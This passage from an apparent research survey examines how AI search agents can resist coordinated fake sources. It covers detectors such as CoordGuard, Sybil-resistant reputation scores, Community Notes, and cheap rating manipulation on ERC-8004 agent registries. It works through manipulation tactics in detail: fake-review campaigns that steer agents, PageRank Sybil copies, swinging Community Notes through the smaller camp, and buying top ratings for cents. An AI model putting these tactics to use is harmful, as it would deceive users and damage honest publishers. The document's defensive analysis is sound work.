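Honest pages that answer the same question also resemble one another. Five accurate reviews of a backup program will all mention its price, its storage limit and whether it restored the files. CoordGuard's score therefore separates attacked questions from ordinary ones only moderately well. Across seven embedding models, a randomly chosen attacked question had a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one 66% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

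The false alarms can also do a lot of harm. In 80% of the ordinary questions where CoordGuard lowered accuracy, the group it removed contained every passage that supported the answer. Near-duplicates accounted for just 1%, so ignoring exact copies would have helped little.

Any such detector is less useful when attacks are rare. At one setting, CoordGuard intervened on 51% of attacked questions and 10% of ordinary ones. If one question in a hundred is under attack, it would intervene on 51 attacked questions and about 990 ordinary ones out of every 10,000, so about 95% of its interventions would be false alarms. If each intervention is a warning, users might start to ignore them, but if it is just one more search, a false alarm would do little harm.

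Bara's theorem explains why better text analysis can't remove the problem entirely. Two pages might both say that a program restored every file, either because two people each tested it or because one person tested it and somebody else reworded the report. If the pages contain the same words in both cases, a method that reads only the pages must treat both cases alike. But the agent should be more confident in the first case, because it provides two tests instead of one.

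Bara then varied the wording and origin of reports separately in an experiment with more than 20,000 language-model calls. A filter estimated how many separate sources of evidence lay behind a set of reports. Changing how similar the reports looked shifted the estimate by an average of 1.4 sources, while a fourfold change in the true number of sources shifted it by 0.04, which was indistinguishable from zero. The filter was measuring the similarity of the reports, not the number of sources behind them.

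Mistaking coordinated reports for independent ones also makes an aggregator far too confident. When Bara produced 32 reports from a single piece of evidence and combined them as if they were independent, the resulting ranges contained the true value only 26% of the time, compared with 94% for the range from one report. When 16 reports each came from a separate piece of evidence, treating them as independent worked as well as accounting for their origins.

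The theorem covers the worst case, in which fake and honest pages read alike. Real attackers may be careless, and CoordGuard's moderate success shows that some fakes leave a detectable pattern. But a language model can rewrite a page for almost nothing, so an agent should expect these patterns to become harder to detect.

### Evidence of independence outside the text

Records of who owns and hosts a site can link pages whose text is nothing alike. Such a link is stronger evidence of common control if it is rare among unrelated sites, just as a shared mistake is stronger evidence of a common source than a shared correct fact. Suppose that 60% of pairs of sites under common control use the same hosting company, and 10% of unrelated pairs do. A shared host then multiplies the odds of common control by six. If one commonly controlled pair in ten shares an advertising account, and one unrelated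 pair in 10,000 does, a shared account multiplies the odds by 1,000. If the chance of common control was 1% before either check, a shared host alone would raise it to about 6%, and a shared account alone to about 91%.

Finding no link between two sources is much weaker evidence than finding one. If only one in ten pairs of sources under common control shares an advertising account, finding separate accounts lowers the odds of common control by only a tenth. An attacker who pays for separate hosting, accounts and companies would leave none of these links. Ownership records are therefore more useful for catching careless fakes than for proving that sources are independent.

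Dates can help in a similar way. If three review sites appeared in the same week and all praised program B within days, the agent has some reason to group them. But a product launch also produces many honest reviews in the same week, and a site's owner can put any date on a page. Copies in a public web archive would be harder to backdate and could show that a page existed before the others it supposedly copied, though not that its author tested anything.

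Sources are closer to independent when each has checked the facts itself. For example, a reviewer who restored a folder could publish the test files, the restoration time and any error messages. Independent tests normally give slightly different results, such as 41, 44 and 52 seconds, so three reports of exactly 43.7 seconds would suggest that all three came from one test. A language model can invent plausible variation, so the agent should give more weight to details it can check, such as an error message that appears when the agent repeats the test.

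Genuine publishers can also lack separate access to the facts, as when five of them copy the same report. Ownership records would correctly show the five as independent, but a record of the evidence would show one source for the claim. Bara distinguishes a record of where reports came from, which can show that they share an origin, from a model of how strongly that shared origin links their errors. An agent needs both to decide whether the five articles should count as one source or slightly more than one.

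*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* recommends that when agents pass summaries to each other, the system should record which evidence supports a conclusion and which connections an agent added itself. A search agent could keep a similar record for each page it reads. If the review and the forum post in a citation chain both led back to the same fake authority, the agent would count one source instead of three. Chen and colleagues likewise argue that agents must rely mainly on checks of origins and citations, with prompts as a supplement.

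### An experiment that would settle the question

Bara's experiment separated wording from origin, but it used artificial documents and no attacker. Chen and colleagues used realistic web pages, but never compared three coordinated fakes with three honest sources that had reached the same conclusion independently. An agent that distrusts both groups equally would score perfectly on their main attack tests. A decisive experiment would separate wording from origin, as Bara did, and use realistic web pages and an attacker, as Chen and colleagues did.

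Researchers could choose programs too new to be in any model's training data. For some programs, five people would each run their own test and write a review. For others, one person would write five reviews under different names, with or without running a test. A language model would then rewrite all the reviews so that the two groups were equally similar in wording. Each group would include both true and false claims, and every agent would see the same number of pages.

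One set of agents would read only the reviews. Another would also get records of ownership, hosting, dates and test files, and a third could run a test of its own. The researchers would measure how often each agent accepted the coordinated claims and how often it rejected the independent ones. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between false rejection rates of 5% and 10%, they would need about 435 cases per condition, far more than the 44 questions in Chen and colleagues' tests.

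The attackers would then get a budget and a full description of the defense, so they could forge the records as well as the reviews. If agents with genuine records could tell the two groups apart and agents with only text could not, builders would have good reason to collect such records. If an ordinary scammer could afford to remove the difference with forged records, only agents that ran their own tests would still have independent evidence.

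## Should a source have one score, or a different score for each agent?

An agent has to turn the links, ratings and ownership records it has collected into source weights. It can use one score per source that all agents share, as PageRank does, or calculate its own scores, starting from sources it already trusts. A shared score is simpler, but a 2005 theorem shows that it also needs a trusted starting point.

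### Copying the whole network

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that a score that depends only on the shape of the network cannot resist Sybil identities unless it gives every site the same score, which would be useless to an agent. Such a score ignores names, so two sites in matching positions always score the same.

The proof describes an attack that works on any network. Suppose site A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. With the usual damping factor of 0.85, PageRank gives A a score of 0.39, B 0.21 and C 0.40. The owner of B now creates three fakes, A′, B′ and C′, and links them to one another in the same pattern. The network then has two identical halves, so C and C′ both score 0.20 (the scores are lower because six sites now share the total). B's owner started with about half of C's score and now controls a site that ties for first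 place, although no honest site links to the fakes.

Any other formula that uses only the links would also give C and C′ the same score, because their link patterns are identical. If the attacker made 99 copies, 99 of the 100 sites tied for first place would be fake.

Attackers can often do well with much less effort. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) states that the theorem holds even if the attacker can add only one identity. In the example, B's owner could create one fake, link B only to it, and have it link back. This would raise B's score from 0.21 to 0.42 and cut C's to 0.08.

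An agent can break the tie between C and C′ if it already knows that C is genuine. The theorem therefore rules out only scores without a privileged starting point, and a shared score can have one. TrustRank gives every site one public score, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because its trust starts from chosen seeds.

### Maximum flow from the asking agent

Computing scores from one participant's viewpoint is necessary but not sufficient to resist Sybil identities. Cheng and Friedman also gave conditions under which such scores do resist them. The scores assign a value to each path of endorsements from the agent to the source, then combine the values. Lengthening a path must never make it more valuable, adding a path must never lower the score, and dividing one path into several must not raise the combined value. An attacker's fakes can only lengthen or divide paths that already reach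 the attacker, so under these conditions no fake can score more than the attacker could have scored alone.

Maximum flow meets these conditions. Each endorsement works like a pipe with a limited capacity, and a source's score is the most that can flow to it from the asking agent through all the pipes. Suppose two attack edges, from honest sites to fakes, have a capacity of 10 each. The attacker can connect the fakes to one another with pipes of any size, but everything that reaches a fake must first cross one of those two edges. No fake can score more than 20, however many fakes there are. If the honest sites that made the two endorsements can receive only 5 units in total from the agent, the limit is 5.

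The limit applies to each fake separately, so it doesn't stop a large number of fakes from outvoting honest sources:

| Number of fakes | Highest score of any fake | Total if the agent adds up their separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 200,000 |

An attacker can also move up the ranking by lowering a rival's score. Suppose the attacker's site scores 20 and a rival scores 25, of which 10 flows through the attacker's site. If the attacker removes the link that carries this flow, the rival drops to 15, below the attacker's 20. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes maximum flow as preventing an attacker from gaining rank. Loiseau says it protects only the size of the score, and this example supports Loiseau.

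Scoring each source by its single best path prevents both kinds of gain. But it ignores most of the evidence, so a site with fifty good endorsements can score the same as a site with one.

### Counting votes with SumUp

*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) describes SumUp, a system that limits the combined influence of fake voters. SumUp sends flow from a trusted vote collector to all the voters at once, and each vote uses one unit of capacity on every link in its path. If every link has a capacity of 1, two links from real accounts to fake ones can carry at most two votes, even with 10,000 fakes behind them.

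This simple version also discards most honest votes, because a collector with five links can receive only five votes. SumUp therefore increases the capacity of links near the collector. The collector sends out a limited number of tickets, which spread through the network level by level. Each link's capacity is one plus the number of tickets that passed along it. More honest votes can then reach the collector, but links that no ticket reaches keep a capacity of one, so a distant attack edge still carries only one vote.

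SumUp adjusts the number of tickets to the number of honest voters, who are usually a small share of the network. On Digg, 99% of popular articles had fewer than 4,000 votes, a number equal to about 1% of active users. In tests on networks from YouTube and Flickr, SumUp collected more than 90% of honest votes and limited false votes to about one per attack edge, far fewer than the number of fakes SybilLimit would accept.

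An attack edge close to the collector can carry many more votes than one farther away. If the collector reports a false vote, SumUp reduces the capacity of the links that carried it. It penalizes links rather than accounts because an attacker could replace a penalized account with a new one. But honest voters who depend on a penalized link also lose capacity, so an attacker could silence them by casting false votes through that link. SumUp doesn't reward correct votes, because an attacker could earn rewards by voting honestly on items they don't care about.

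Tran and colleagues applied SumUp to Digg's records and found hundreds of suspicious articles among those the site had marked as popular. They checked a sample by hand and estimated that at least half of the suspicious articles showed strong evidence of a Sybil attack.

SumUp can use a personal collector for each user or a few collectors chosen for everyone. The shared version produces a single ranking, but its quality depends on who the collectors are. Like SybilLimit, both versions assume that attack edges are hard to get.

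### When every fake can spend its score

In some networks, members who work for others, for instance by uploading files, earn a good score that entitles them to receive work in return. *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms* (Seuken and Parkes, 2011) argued that results such as those for maximum flow do not carry over to these networks. The owner of a website mainly wants that one site to rank well, but in a work-sharing network every fake member with a good score can receive work.

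It can be proved that fakes can always obtain free work if the scoring system meets four conditions: (1) scores do not depend on members' names, (2) scores do not depend on members with no connections, (3) members cannot gain by lying about past work, and (4) one member's report is sometimes enough to make a stranger look trustworthy. To prove this, suppose member *j* truthfully reports that a stranger *k* has worked for *j*, and this persuades member *i* to work for *k*. If *j* then invents a member and makes the same report about it, *i* cannot tell the fake from *k* and must treat it equally well.

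In one example, *j* has done 10 units of work for *i*, then creates three fakes and claims that each has done 10 units for *j*. If *i* believes the claims, each fake can get work, and *j* can create more fakes when their scores run out.

Stannat and colleagues objected that *j*'s original 10 units were part of what the attacker put into the attack. One fake that obtains 10 units only recovers those units, so the proof didn't show that an attacker could gain an unlimited amount from a given contribution. Stannat and colleagues report that Seuken and Parkes agreed.

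The objection led to a correction of the proof, but the problem returns in the many systems that also meet one more condition, which is that adding a fake never lowers the scores of the existing ones. The attacker can then keep adding fakes without contributing more than the original 10 units. If each fake obtains 10 units, a hundred fakes bring in 1,000 and a thousand bring in 10,000. Stannat and colleagues proved that the fakes' combined score stays limited if, among other conditions, all the fakes that one member vouches for directly must share what a single fake could have earned.

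*Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (Seuken and Parkes, 2014) had already described a similar trade-off. If a trusted member can introduce any number of strangers and each gets the full benefit, unlimited gains are possible. A weaker form of trust in introductions can limit these gains but does not eliminate them.

This dispute matters for search agents because their situation falls between the two cases. The company behind program B wants only one program to rank well, but each fake review recommending it can add weight. An agent that scores each review separately by maximum flow and then adds the scores has the same problem as the work-sharing network. The agent should instead calculate the flow to all the reviews together, as SumUp does for votes.

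Even a limit on the combined score helps only if receiving help uses up some of the recipient's score. Stannat and colleagues give the example of personalized PageRank, where all scores add up to 1. If an agent always helps whoever has the highest score, and the help doesn't lower that score, a fake at the top can keep receiving help indefinitely.

### Hitting time compared with PageRank

Under PageRank, an attacker can raise a page's score by sending the imaginary visitor to a fake page and straight back. Hitting time prevents this by measuring only the chance that the visitor reaches the page at all before the walk ends. In the personalized version, each walk starts from the agent asking for the score and has a 15% chance of ending at each step. A site's own links can't raise its score, because the visitor follows them only after reaching the site.

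In the three-site example, if A is the asking agent, B has a hitting-time score of 0.67 and C has 0.79. B's owner can't raise B's score by adding fakes, but can put B ahead by removing its link to C, which lowers C's score to 0.43. Removing links can take away only the visits to C that pass through B, so B can never overtake a site whose score is at least twice its own.

Liu, Parkes and Seuken (2016), in *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils*, worked out the best attack on four versions of these scores. In each case, the attacker removes all links to other participants. The number of fakes differs:

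| Score | Fakes in the best attack | What the fakes contribute |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank | As many as possible | Some walks start at them, and they send visitors back |
| Shared hitting time | As many as possible | Some walks start at them |
| Personalized PageRank | One | It sends visitors back |
| Personalized hitting time | None | Nothing |

In simulated networks of 500 participants, a single fake moved an attacker up by roughly 70 places on average under personalized PageRank, but fakes gave attackers no gain under personalized hitting time.

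They also tested how well the scores helped honest participants choose reliable partners. In networks of 100 participants where each manipulator had ten fakes, personalized hitting time worked best once manipulators made up more than about 4% of participants in sparse networks or 10% in dense ones. Below those levels, PageRank and shared hitting time did slightly better in sparse networks, while a plain average of everyone's ratings did best in dense networks because each participant had many honest ratings.

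These results come from artificial networks in which most participants were honest and no honest participant endorsed a fake. If an honest site endorsed a fake directly, the fake could earn a score of its own.

Personalized hitting time also limits the fakes' combined score, unlike maximum flow calculated for each fake separately. As with PageRank, a walk that reaches the attacker's sites visits about 6.7 pages on average from then on. If 1% of the agent's walks reach those sites, all the fakes together can score at most about 0.067, however many there are.

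### The case for a shared score

Personal scores resist fakes well, but they are hard to compare. If one agent gives a review site a score of 0.6 and another gives it 0.1, the difference may reflect only their starting points. With a shared score, two agents can discuss the same number, and a publisher that thinks its score is too low can ask for an explanation.

Outsiders can also audit a shared score. If the seeds, links and formula are public, a researcher can repeat the calculation and check whether a site has an unexplained advantage. To check personal scores the same way, the researcher would need each user's list of trusted sources, which could reveal the user's politics, religion or health problems.

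A shared score helps new agents too. An agent that has never endorsed anything has no outgoing paths, so maximum flow gives every source a score of zero. The agent needs someone else's starting points until it has its own. A shared score may also protect users from their own mistakes. If a user trusts a fake medical institute, a personal score will spread that trust to whatever the institute recommends.

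An agent can combine a shared score with a personal one and gradually rely less on the shared one. If the shared score counts for a quarter of the total, and an attacker can raise it by 0.2 but can't raise the personal score, the combined score rises by at most 0.05. A new agent might start with the shared score alone and reduce its weight as the user confirms more sources.

### Community Notes and agreement across camps

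Community Notes, the system that adds explanatory notes to posts on X, produces one shared result without choosing seeds. Contributors rate notes as helpful or unhelpful, and the system favors notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Its basic formula predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is a baseline for all ratings, and *i*ᵤ is higher for users who rate generously. The numbers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ represent the viewpoints of the user and the note. Their product is positive when the two lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness after accounting for viewpoint. The software estimates all these values by making the predicted ratings as close as possible to the actual ones, with a penalty for large values. In the basic version, X shows a note as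 helpful if *i*ₙ reaches about 0.4.

A large crowd on one side isn't enough to get a note shown, as a simplified case illustrates. Suppose two camps have viewpoints of 1 and −1, everyone is equally generous, and *μ* is 0.3. Without the penalty for large values, *i*ₙ is the average of the two camps' average ratings, minus 0.3. If 1,000 people in one camp give a note an average of 0.9 and ten people in the other give it 0.1, *i*ₙ is 0.2, and the note stays hidden. Even if a million fakes joined the larger camp and rated the note 1, *i*ₙ would rise only to 0.25.

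An attacker would do much better by joining the smaller camp. If nine fakes first rated other notes as that camp does and then rated this note 1, the camp's average would rise from 0.1 to about 0.53. That would raise *i*ₙ to about 0.41, and the note would appear.

Suppressing a good note can be just as easy. If both camps gave a note 0.9, *i*ₙ would be 0.6. Nine fakes in the smaller camp could rate it 0 and bring *i*ₙ down to about 0.39, just below the threshold. To promote a note that one camp dislikes, the attacker has to raise that camp's average, but to hide a note that both camps like, the attacker can lower either camp's average far enough. The attacker will choose the camp with fewer raters on that note.

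Cheng and Friedman's copying attack also works in principle, because the formula has no trusted starting point. An attacker who duplicated every rater would have half the votes in both camps. X therefore has to limit fake accounts in other ways, such as requiring contributors to verify a phone number. It also publishes the code and ratings, so outsiders can look for accounts that behave normally for months and then vote together on one note.

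If two news sites that usually disagree report the same fact, their agreement is better evidence than agreement between two sites that usually agree, so a search agent could give it more weight. This method suits politics better than product reviews, since reviewers of backup software, for example, may not form stable camps.

### Who chooses the starting points

Each agent could start from sources its own user trusts, but most users will probably never list any, and millions of agents will use the defaults of a few providers. Agents with the same starting sources and the same data give every source the same score, so these agents' scores would not actually be personal.

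Shared defaults make each seed a more valuable target. Suppose 10 million agents use one list, and a corrupted seed would lead one user in 1,000 to buy a worthless $30 program. The attacker would earn $300,000 and could profitably spend almost that much bribing or hacking the seed. If the agents were divided equally among 1,000 separately chosen lists, corrupting a seed on one of them would bring in only $300.

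A provider could vary the seeds by giving each agent a random selection from a longer list, but any agent that drew a fake seed would then rely on it more. Suppose one of 1,000 seeds is fake. If every agent uses the whole list, the fake supplies 0.1% of each agent's starting trust, which will rarely change an answer. If each agent instead draws 20 seeds at random, only 2% of agents get the fake, but it supplies 5% of their starting trust and could change their answers when a choice is close. The provider could find the fake more easily, though, by comparing those agents' answers with everyone else's.

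Random selection does not protect against a provider that chooses the list badly or favors its business partners. An agent could instead score a source once with each of five lists compiled by separate organizations and use the median. If two lists were corrupt, the median would still lie within the range of the three honest scores. To push it outside that range, an attacker would have to corrupt three lists, or set up three organizations that looked independent and get the provider to accept them.

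Honest organizations can also miss the same sources. Five lists compiled in the United States might all leave out the best sources on a bank in Kenya or a medicine sold only in India. Providers could let users add local seeds, with a cap on how much starting trust each addition receives. The cap would prevent a single fake site that a scammer persuaded a user to add from outweighing the defaults. It would also limit how much a user who knows more than the provider about a local subject could correct those defaults.

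## What weight costs an attacker and an honest newcomer

A cap on new seeds holds back a scammer's site and a good local newspaper equally, because the agent has no record of either. Requiring links, a deposit, an identity check or a history of accurate claims before a source gains weight also holds back both. A useful barrier therefore has to be much harder for attackers to meet than for honest newcomers.

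### Why free names make newcomers pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large online group whose members can change their names for free. In each round, a share *α* of the members leaves, the same number of new members arrives, and the group splits into random pairs. Two members who cooperate gain 1 each. A member who cheats a cooperating partner gains 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Members can see everything that has happened under a partner's name, but not who is using it.

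When names are permanent, members can trust newcomers and punish cheaters in the next round. But if members can change names at will, a cheater can come back as a trusted newcomer. The group could try to deter this by agreeing that everyone will cheat forever after a single offense, but then one mistyped key would end cooperation.

A sturdier rule makes newcomers pay dues. Newcomers always cooperate, and established members who meet them cheat with probability *q*. To see how large *q* must be, suppose a member cheats for an extra gain of 1 and then returns under a new name. The member stays for another round with probability 1 − *α*. Being new then costs 2 if the next partner is established and cheats. It costs 1 if the next partner is also new, because an established member could have cheated that partner. Leaving aside honest mistakes, the expected cost is

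(1 − *α*) × *q* × [2(1 − *α*) + *α*] = (1 − *α*)(2 − *α*)*q*

Cheating gives no advantage once this reaches 1, so *q* must be at least 1/((1 − *α*)(2 − *α*)). If a tenth of the members leave each round, the minimum is about 58%. A newcomer then loses an average of 0.05 in the first round instead of gaining 1. The group loses about 5% of what full cooperation would produce, or 14% if a quarter of the members leave each round.

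Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large group whose members sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than treating all newcomers worse than established members. If newcomers were treated just as well, somebody would cheat and rejoin as a newcomer. The group could treat newcomers well after any round without cheating, but in a large group somebody makes a mistake that looks like cheating in almost every round.

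Dues are less wasteful when someone receives part of what the newcomer loses. When an established member cheats a newcomer, the member gains half of the newcomer's loss. Friedman and Resnick found that rules that only restrict newcomers, such as limiting them to small transactions at first, waste more because nobody receives what the newcomer gives up. An agent that ignores all new sources is closer to this second case, since the sources lose readers and the agent loses information. DSybil's zero starting trust causes the same kind of loss.

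Both kinds of burden exist in practice. When strangers met online to trade cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send the cards first. Someone who said she was 15 deceived a support group of about 400 parents of premature babies for months. The group then began checking that its members really were parents of premature babies, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

In the model, everyone can see an accurate history of every name. Web sources have no such history, and attackers can fake parts of one, so honest newcomers on the web may be distrusted for longer than the model implies.

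### Entry fees and once-in-a-lifetime names

An entry fee can replace the dues. If a new name costs enough, nobody gains by cheating and starting again, so members can trust newcomers immediately. In AgentValve, the payment system designed by Zhang and colleagues, a new service provider pays such a fee to get a first link from a trusted starting participant.

A fee high enough to deter rich members from cheating can keep poor members out, because people value money differently. Suppose a tenth of the members leave each round, so that a typical member stays for ten rounds and gains 10 units from full cooperation. Suppose also that each unit is worth $1 to a poor member and $100 to a rich one. The fee must then be about $111 to deter a rich member from cheating for a gain of one unit. A poor member would receive only $10 worth of benefit from joining, and so would stay away.

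Returning the fees to the members in equal shares would reduce this problem, but people who expected to leave early would still lose money. Friedman and Resnick also mention a bond that members forfeit if they misbehave. Unlike a plain fee, the bond requires an authority to judge members' behavior.

Their preferred remedy is a once-in-a-lifetime name. An intermediary gives each person one certified name for a particular setting, such as a group of forums. People can still use ordinary names there, but others will distrust anyone who does. In the model, this restores full cooperation without a fee, because a certified newcomer can't cheat and then return under another certified name.

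The intermediary can certify a name without knowing it by using a blind signature. This works like signing a sealed envelope that contains a sheet of carbon paper and a letter bearing the name. The signature passes through to the letter, which the applicant then takes out and shows to other members as proof. The intermediary could still guess the name if the applicant used it immediately, so applicants should wait for a random period.

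This was an early version of the personhood credentials described above, and rented identities undermine it in the same way. It also has the same trade-off, since a name that covers more sites makes a bad record harder to escape but gives its owner less privacy.

### Nearly free ratings for AI agents

The public blockchain registries that list AI agents under the ERC-8004 standard provide the closest live measurement of what happens when names and endorsements cost almost nothing. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner or operator can rate it. The ratings cover agents rather than web pages, so they don't show how much a fake website costs.

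*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers about 155,000 ratings from three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to mid-May 2026. On each blockchain, 98.7% to 100% of the ratings came without evidence of a payment or a completed task. On Base, 41% of the rated agents had no link to a registration file, the document that describes what an agent does.

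The registries don't require evidence for a rating, so a rating without any may still be real. Xiong and colleagues therefore also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent a payment of the kind x402 uses, and only 6.2% had. Some of the others may have used free agents or paid in another way.

### How the researchers flagged reviewers

A new blockchain wallet usually needs currency for transaction fees before it can submit a rating. Xiong and colleagues looked up who had first sent currency to each reviewer's wallet, then traced these payments back from funder to funder. They treated reviewers whose wallets led back to the same original funder as possibly coordinated. This flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base.

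Accounts with the same funder may have different owners. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay thousands of unrelated customers from a single wallet, so a method like this will group strangers together unless it excludes such wallets. A company that pays new users' first fees could cause the same error.

The method can also miss fakes, because an attacker can fund each wallet through a different exchange account or through a blockchain program. The researchers excluded programs as funders from their main analysis, but they examined those wallets separately and found 80 on Base that one operator had funded through the same program. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then did nothing more. That pattern is much stronger evidence of coordination than a shared funder alone.

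Coordinated reviewers don't always raise scores. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote almost three-quarters of all the ratings, and most of their scores were 70. The researchers also found that, among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed it on Base. Some of these groups may be automated rating services rather than owners praising their own agents.

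Removing every flagged rating would leave 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base without any rating. This would put many established agents back in the position of newcomers, including any honest ones whose reviewers the filter had flagged by mistake.

### The price of a score of 90

The standard's summary function averages the ratings, and a single rating can be a huge positive or negative number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 prevents this, but an attacker can still add many top ratings.

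Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and the attacker wants to raise the average to *t*. After *k* extra ratings of 100, the average is (*nm* + 100*k*)/(*n* + *k*). Setting this equal to *t* gives

*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*)

rounded up to a whole number. For an agent with 20 ratings and an average of 80, reaching 90 takes 20 × 10/10 = 20 top ratings. At the median fee on Base, $0.0027 per rating, they cost about five cents. The same 20 ratings would cost about $1.10 on Ethereum. If the agent had 2,000 honest ratings instead of 20, the attacker would need 2,000 top ratings, which would still cost only $5.40 on Base.

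Most agents have far fewer than 20 ratings. In the median case, one top rating was enough to reach 90, so the median cost was a single fee of $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum.

Damaging a competitor can take even less effort. If a rival has 20 ratings with an average of 95, two ratings of 0 lower the average to about 86. An honest newcomer with one or two customers is especially exposed, because a single false rating makes up half or a third of its record.

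Xiong and colleagues compared the fee on Base with the payments agents there had received. Among agents with at least one payment the researchers could trace, the median had received $0.70, or 259 times the fee. But an attacker couldn't necessarily capture that money, and $0.70 is a small sum. Manipulation could become more common if agents start to handle larger sums.

Among other changes, the researchers recommend requiring proof of a real transaction and making influence more expensive when more money depends on the score. Proof of payment alone would be a weak barrier, since an attacker can pay its own agent and get the money back.

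### What each approach charges

The other approaches all charge more than ERC-8004, but for different things. In the table below, the identity prices come from The Star and Gizmodo, and the stake figure is based on CoinDesk's estimate of the value of UMA tokens.

| Approach | What an attacker must buy | Price | What the cost grows with | What an honest newcomer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsements from seeds | Links from honest sites | Not researched | Influence sought | Almost no weight until a trusted site links to it |
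| Money at risk | Tokens or deposits | About $20 million to control UMA's vote of March 2025 | Influence sought, if weight is proportional to stake | Interest on the deposit, about $100 for $1,000 locked up for two years |
| Verified identity | A verified account, person or company for each fake | $0.08 for a phone check on Facebook; from about $30 for an iris-based ID in 2023 | Number of fakes | The time or cost of the check, and some privacy |
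| Past accuracy | A record of good recommendations | Not researched | Influence sought; under DSybil, extra fakes add little | Good work that carries no weight at first |

The stake figure is the cost of buying the votes outright. Bribery of staked votes could cost much less.

A cost that grows with the number of fakes mainly stops attacks that need many of them. The company behind program B needs only three fake reviewers, so it would pay $90 for iris-based identities at $30 each. A thousand identities would cost $30,000, more than the $20,000 in commissions its fake review earned in the earlier example.

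A cost that grows with influence works against small campaigns too. If two honest reviewers of program A have each staked $1,000, the company must stake $2,000 to match them, whether it uses three fake reviewers or 3,000. But an honest newcomer who wants that much influence must also stake $2,000.

An entry fee can cost a fake site more per month than an honest one if the fake is caught early. An honest site that pays $120 to enter and publishes for five years pays $2 a month, while a fake site that pays the same fee and loses its weight after one month pays $120 a month. If nobody catches the fake, it pays no more than the honest site, so the fee's value as a barrier depends on how well fakes are detected.

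This difference doesn't help sources that post only once. The employee who warns that program B fails to restore files would pay the full entry cost for one post and has no reason to spend years building a record.

### Combining several defenses

An attacker who gets past one barrier may fail at another. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) explores this idea with MagMell, a design for a network where researchers publish papers without prior review. The inspiration is HIV treatment, which combines drugs because a virus that resists one class of drug usually remains vulnerable to the others.

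MagMell scores authors on up to ten measures. The measures depend on five resources that an attacker would have to fake: identities, human time, reputation put at stake, consistent behavior over long periods, and support from separate communities. An author's rank depends on their lowest score. Suppose an author scores 50 for recognition by others and 50 for the trustworthiness of those who gave it. Praise from fake accounts might raise the recognition score to 95 and lower the trustworthiness score to 20. The average would rise to 57.5, but the lowest score would fall to 20.

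Only recognition affects an author's rank at every score. The other measures lower the rank only when a score is unusually bad. In an earlier version, every measure affected the rank at every score, and an inactive newcomer ranked above 89% of accounts while a strong, established researcher ranked above only 75%.

To join MagMell, a newcomer normally needs a member to vouch for them and put some reputation at risk for a year. Each member can vouch for only about five newcomers a year. MagMell has no entry fee, because Prost accepts Friedman and Resnick's argument that fees exclude people with little money.

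Prost has not built the system but has tested parts of it on synthetic data. The table shows how many percentage points each of four kinds of attack changed the rank of a newcomer with one strong paper. It also shows how closely rank followed quality among honest accounts, where 1 would be a perfect match. The geometric mean multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so a very low score pulls it down more than it would an ordinary average.

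| How the system combines scores | 100 endorsements from fakes | 100 endorsements from a colluding group | 50 machine-written papers | 5 machine-written papers | Match with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −62 | −62 | −61 | +3 | 0.51 |
| Average | +34 | −12 | −2 | −10 | 0.62 |
| Geometric mean | −19 | −43 | −33 | −22 | 0.57 |
| Recognition alone | +33 | +38 | +18 | +3 | 0.56 |

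How much combining the measures helped depended on the method. Under the average, endorsements from fakes raised the attacker's rank about as much as under recognition alone, because the gain in recognition outweighed the loss of trustworthiness. Taking the lowest score made all the larger attacks lower the attacker's rank sharply, though an attack with a few machine-written papers still raised it slightly. It also ranked honest authors least accurately. The geometric mean was more accurate, and no attack tested raised the attacker's rank under it, so Prost doesn't conclude that taking the lowest score is better.

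These attacks followed fixed plans. An attacker who searched for the best mixture of tricks might do better, but Prost has only planned a test of this, not run it. In an idealized model where the system takes the lowest score, Prost proved that either some mixture raises every score by more than it costs, or the attacker's net gain is at most the gap between their highest and lowest honest scores.

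Large groups can also weaken alarms that compare accounts with one another. In one simulation, colluding authors made up 5% of the population, but the alarms flagged only about the worst 2% on each measure. The colluders ranked 34 points above honest authors of equal quality, compared with 45 points above without alarms. Adding a fixed limit on mutual endorsement put them 27 points below those honest authors. When identities are cheap, an attacker can easily become a large share of a population, so fixed limits are safer where honest behavior has a natural range.

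Under the combination, alarms also lowered about 5% of honest accounts by at least ten percentage points in rank, enough to send them to a human examiner. Honest people with unusual habits, such as fast readers, went to an examiner nearly three times as often as others.

A newcomer started above about 27% of accounts, so 23% of honest accounts would have gained by abandoning their names and starting again. Starting newcomers in the middle would tempt about half of honest accounts to do this. Starting them lower would tempt fewer but hold back every honest newcomer.

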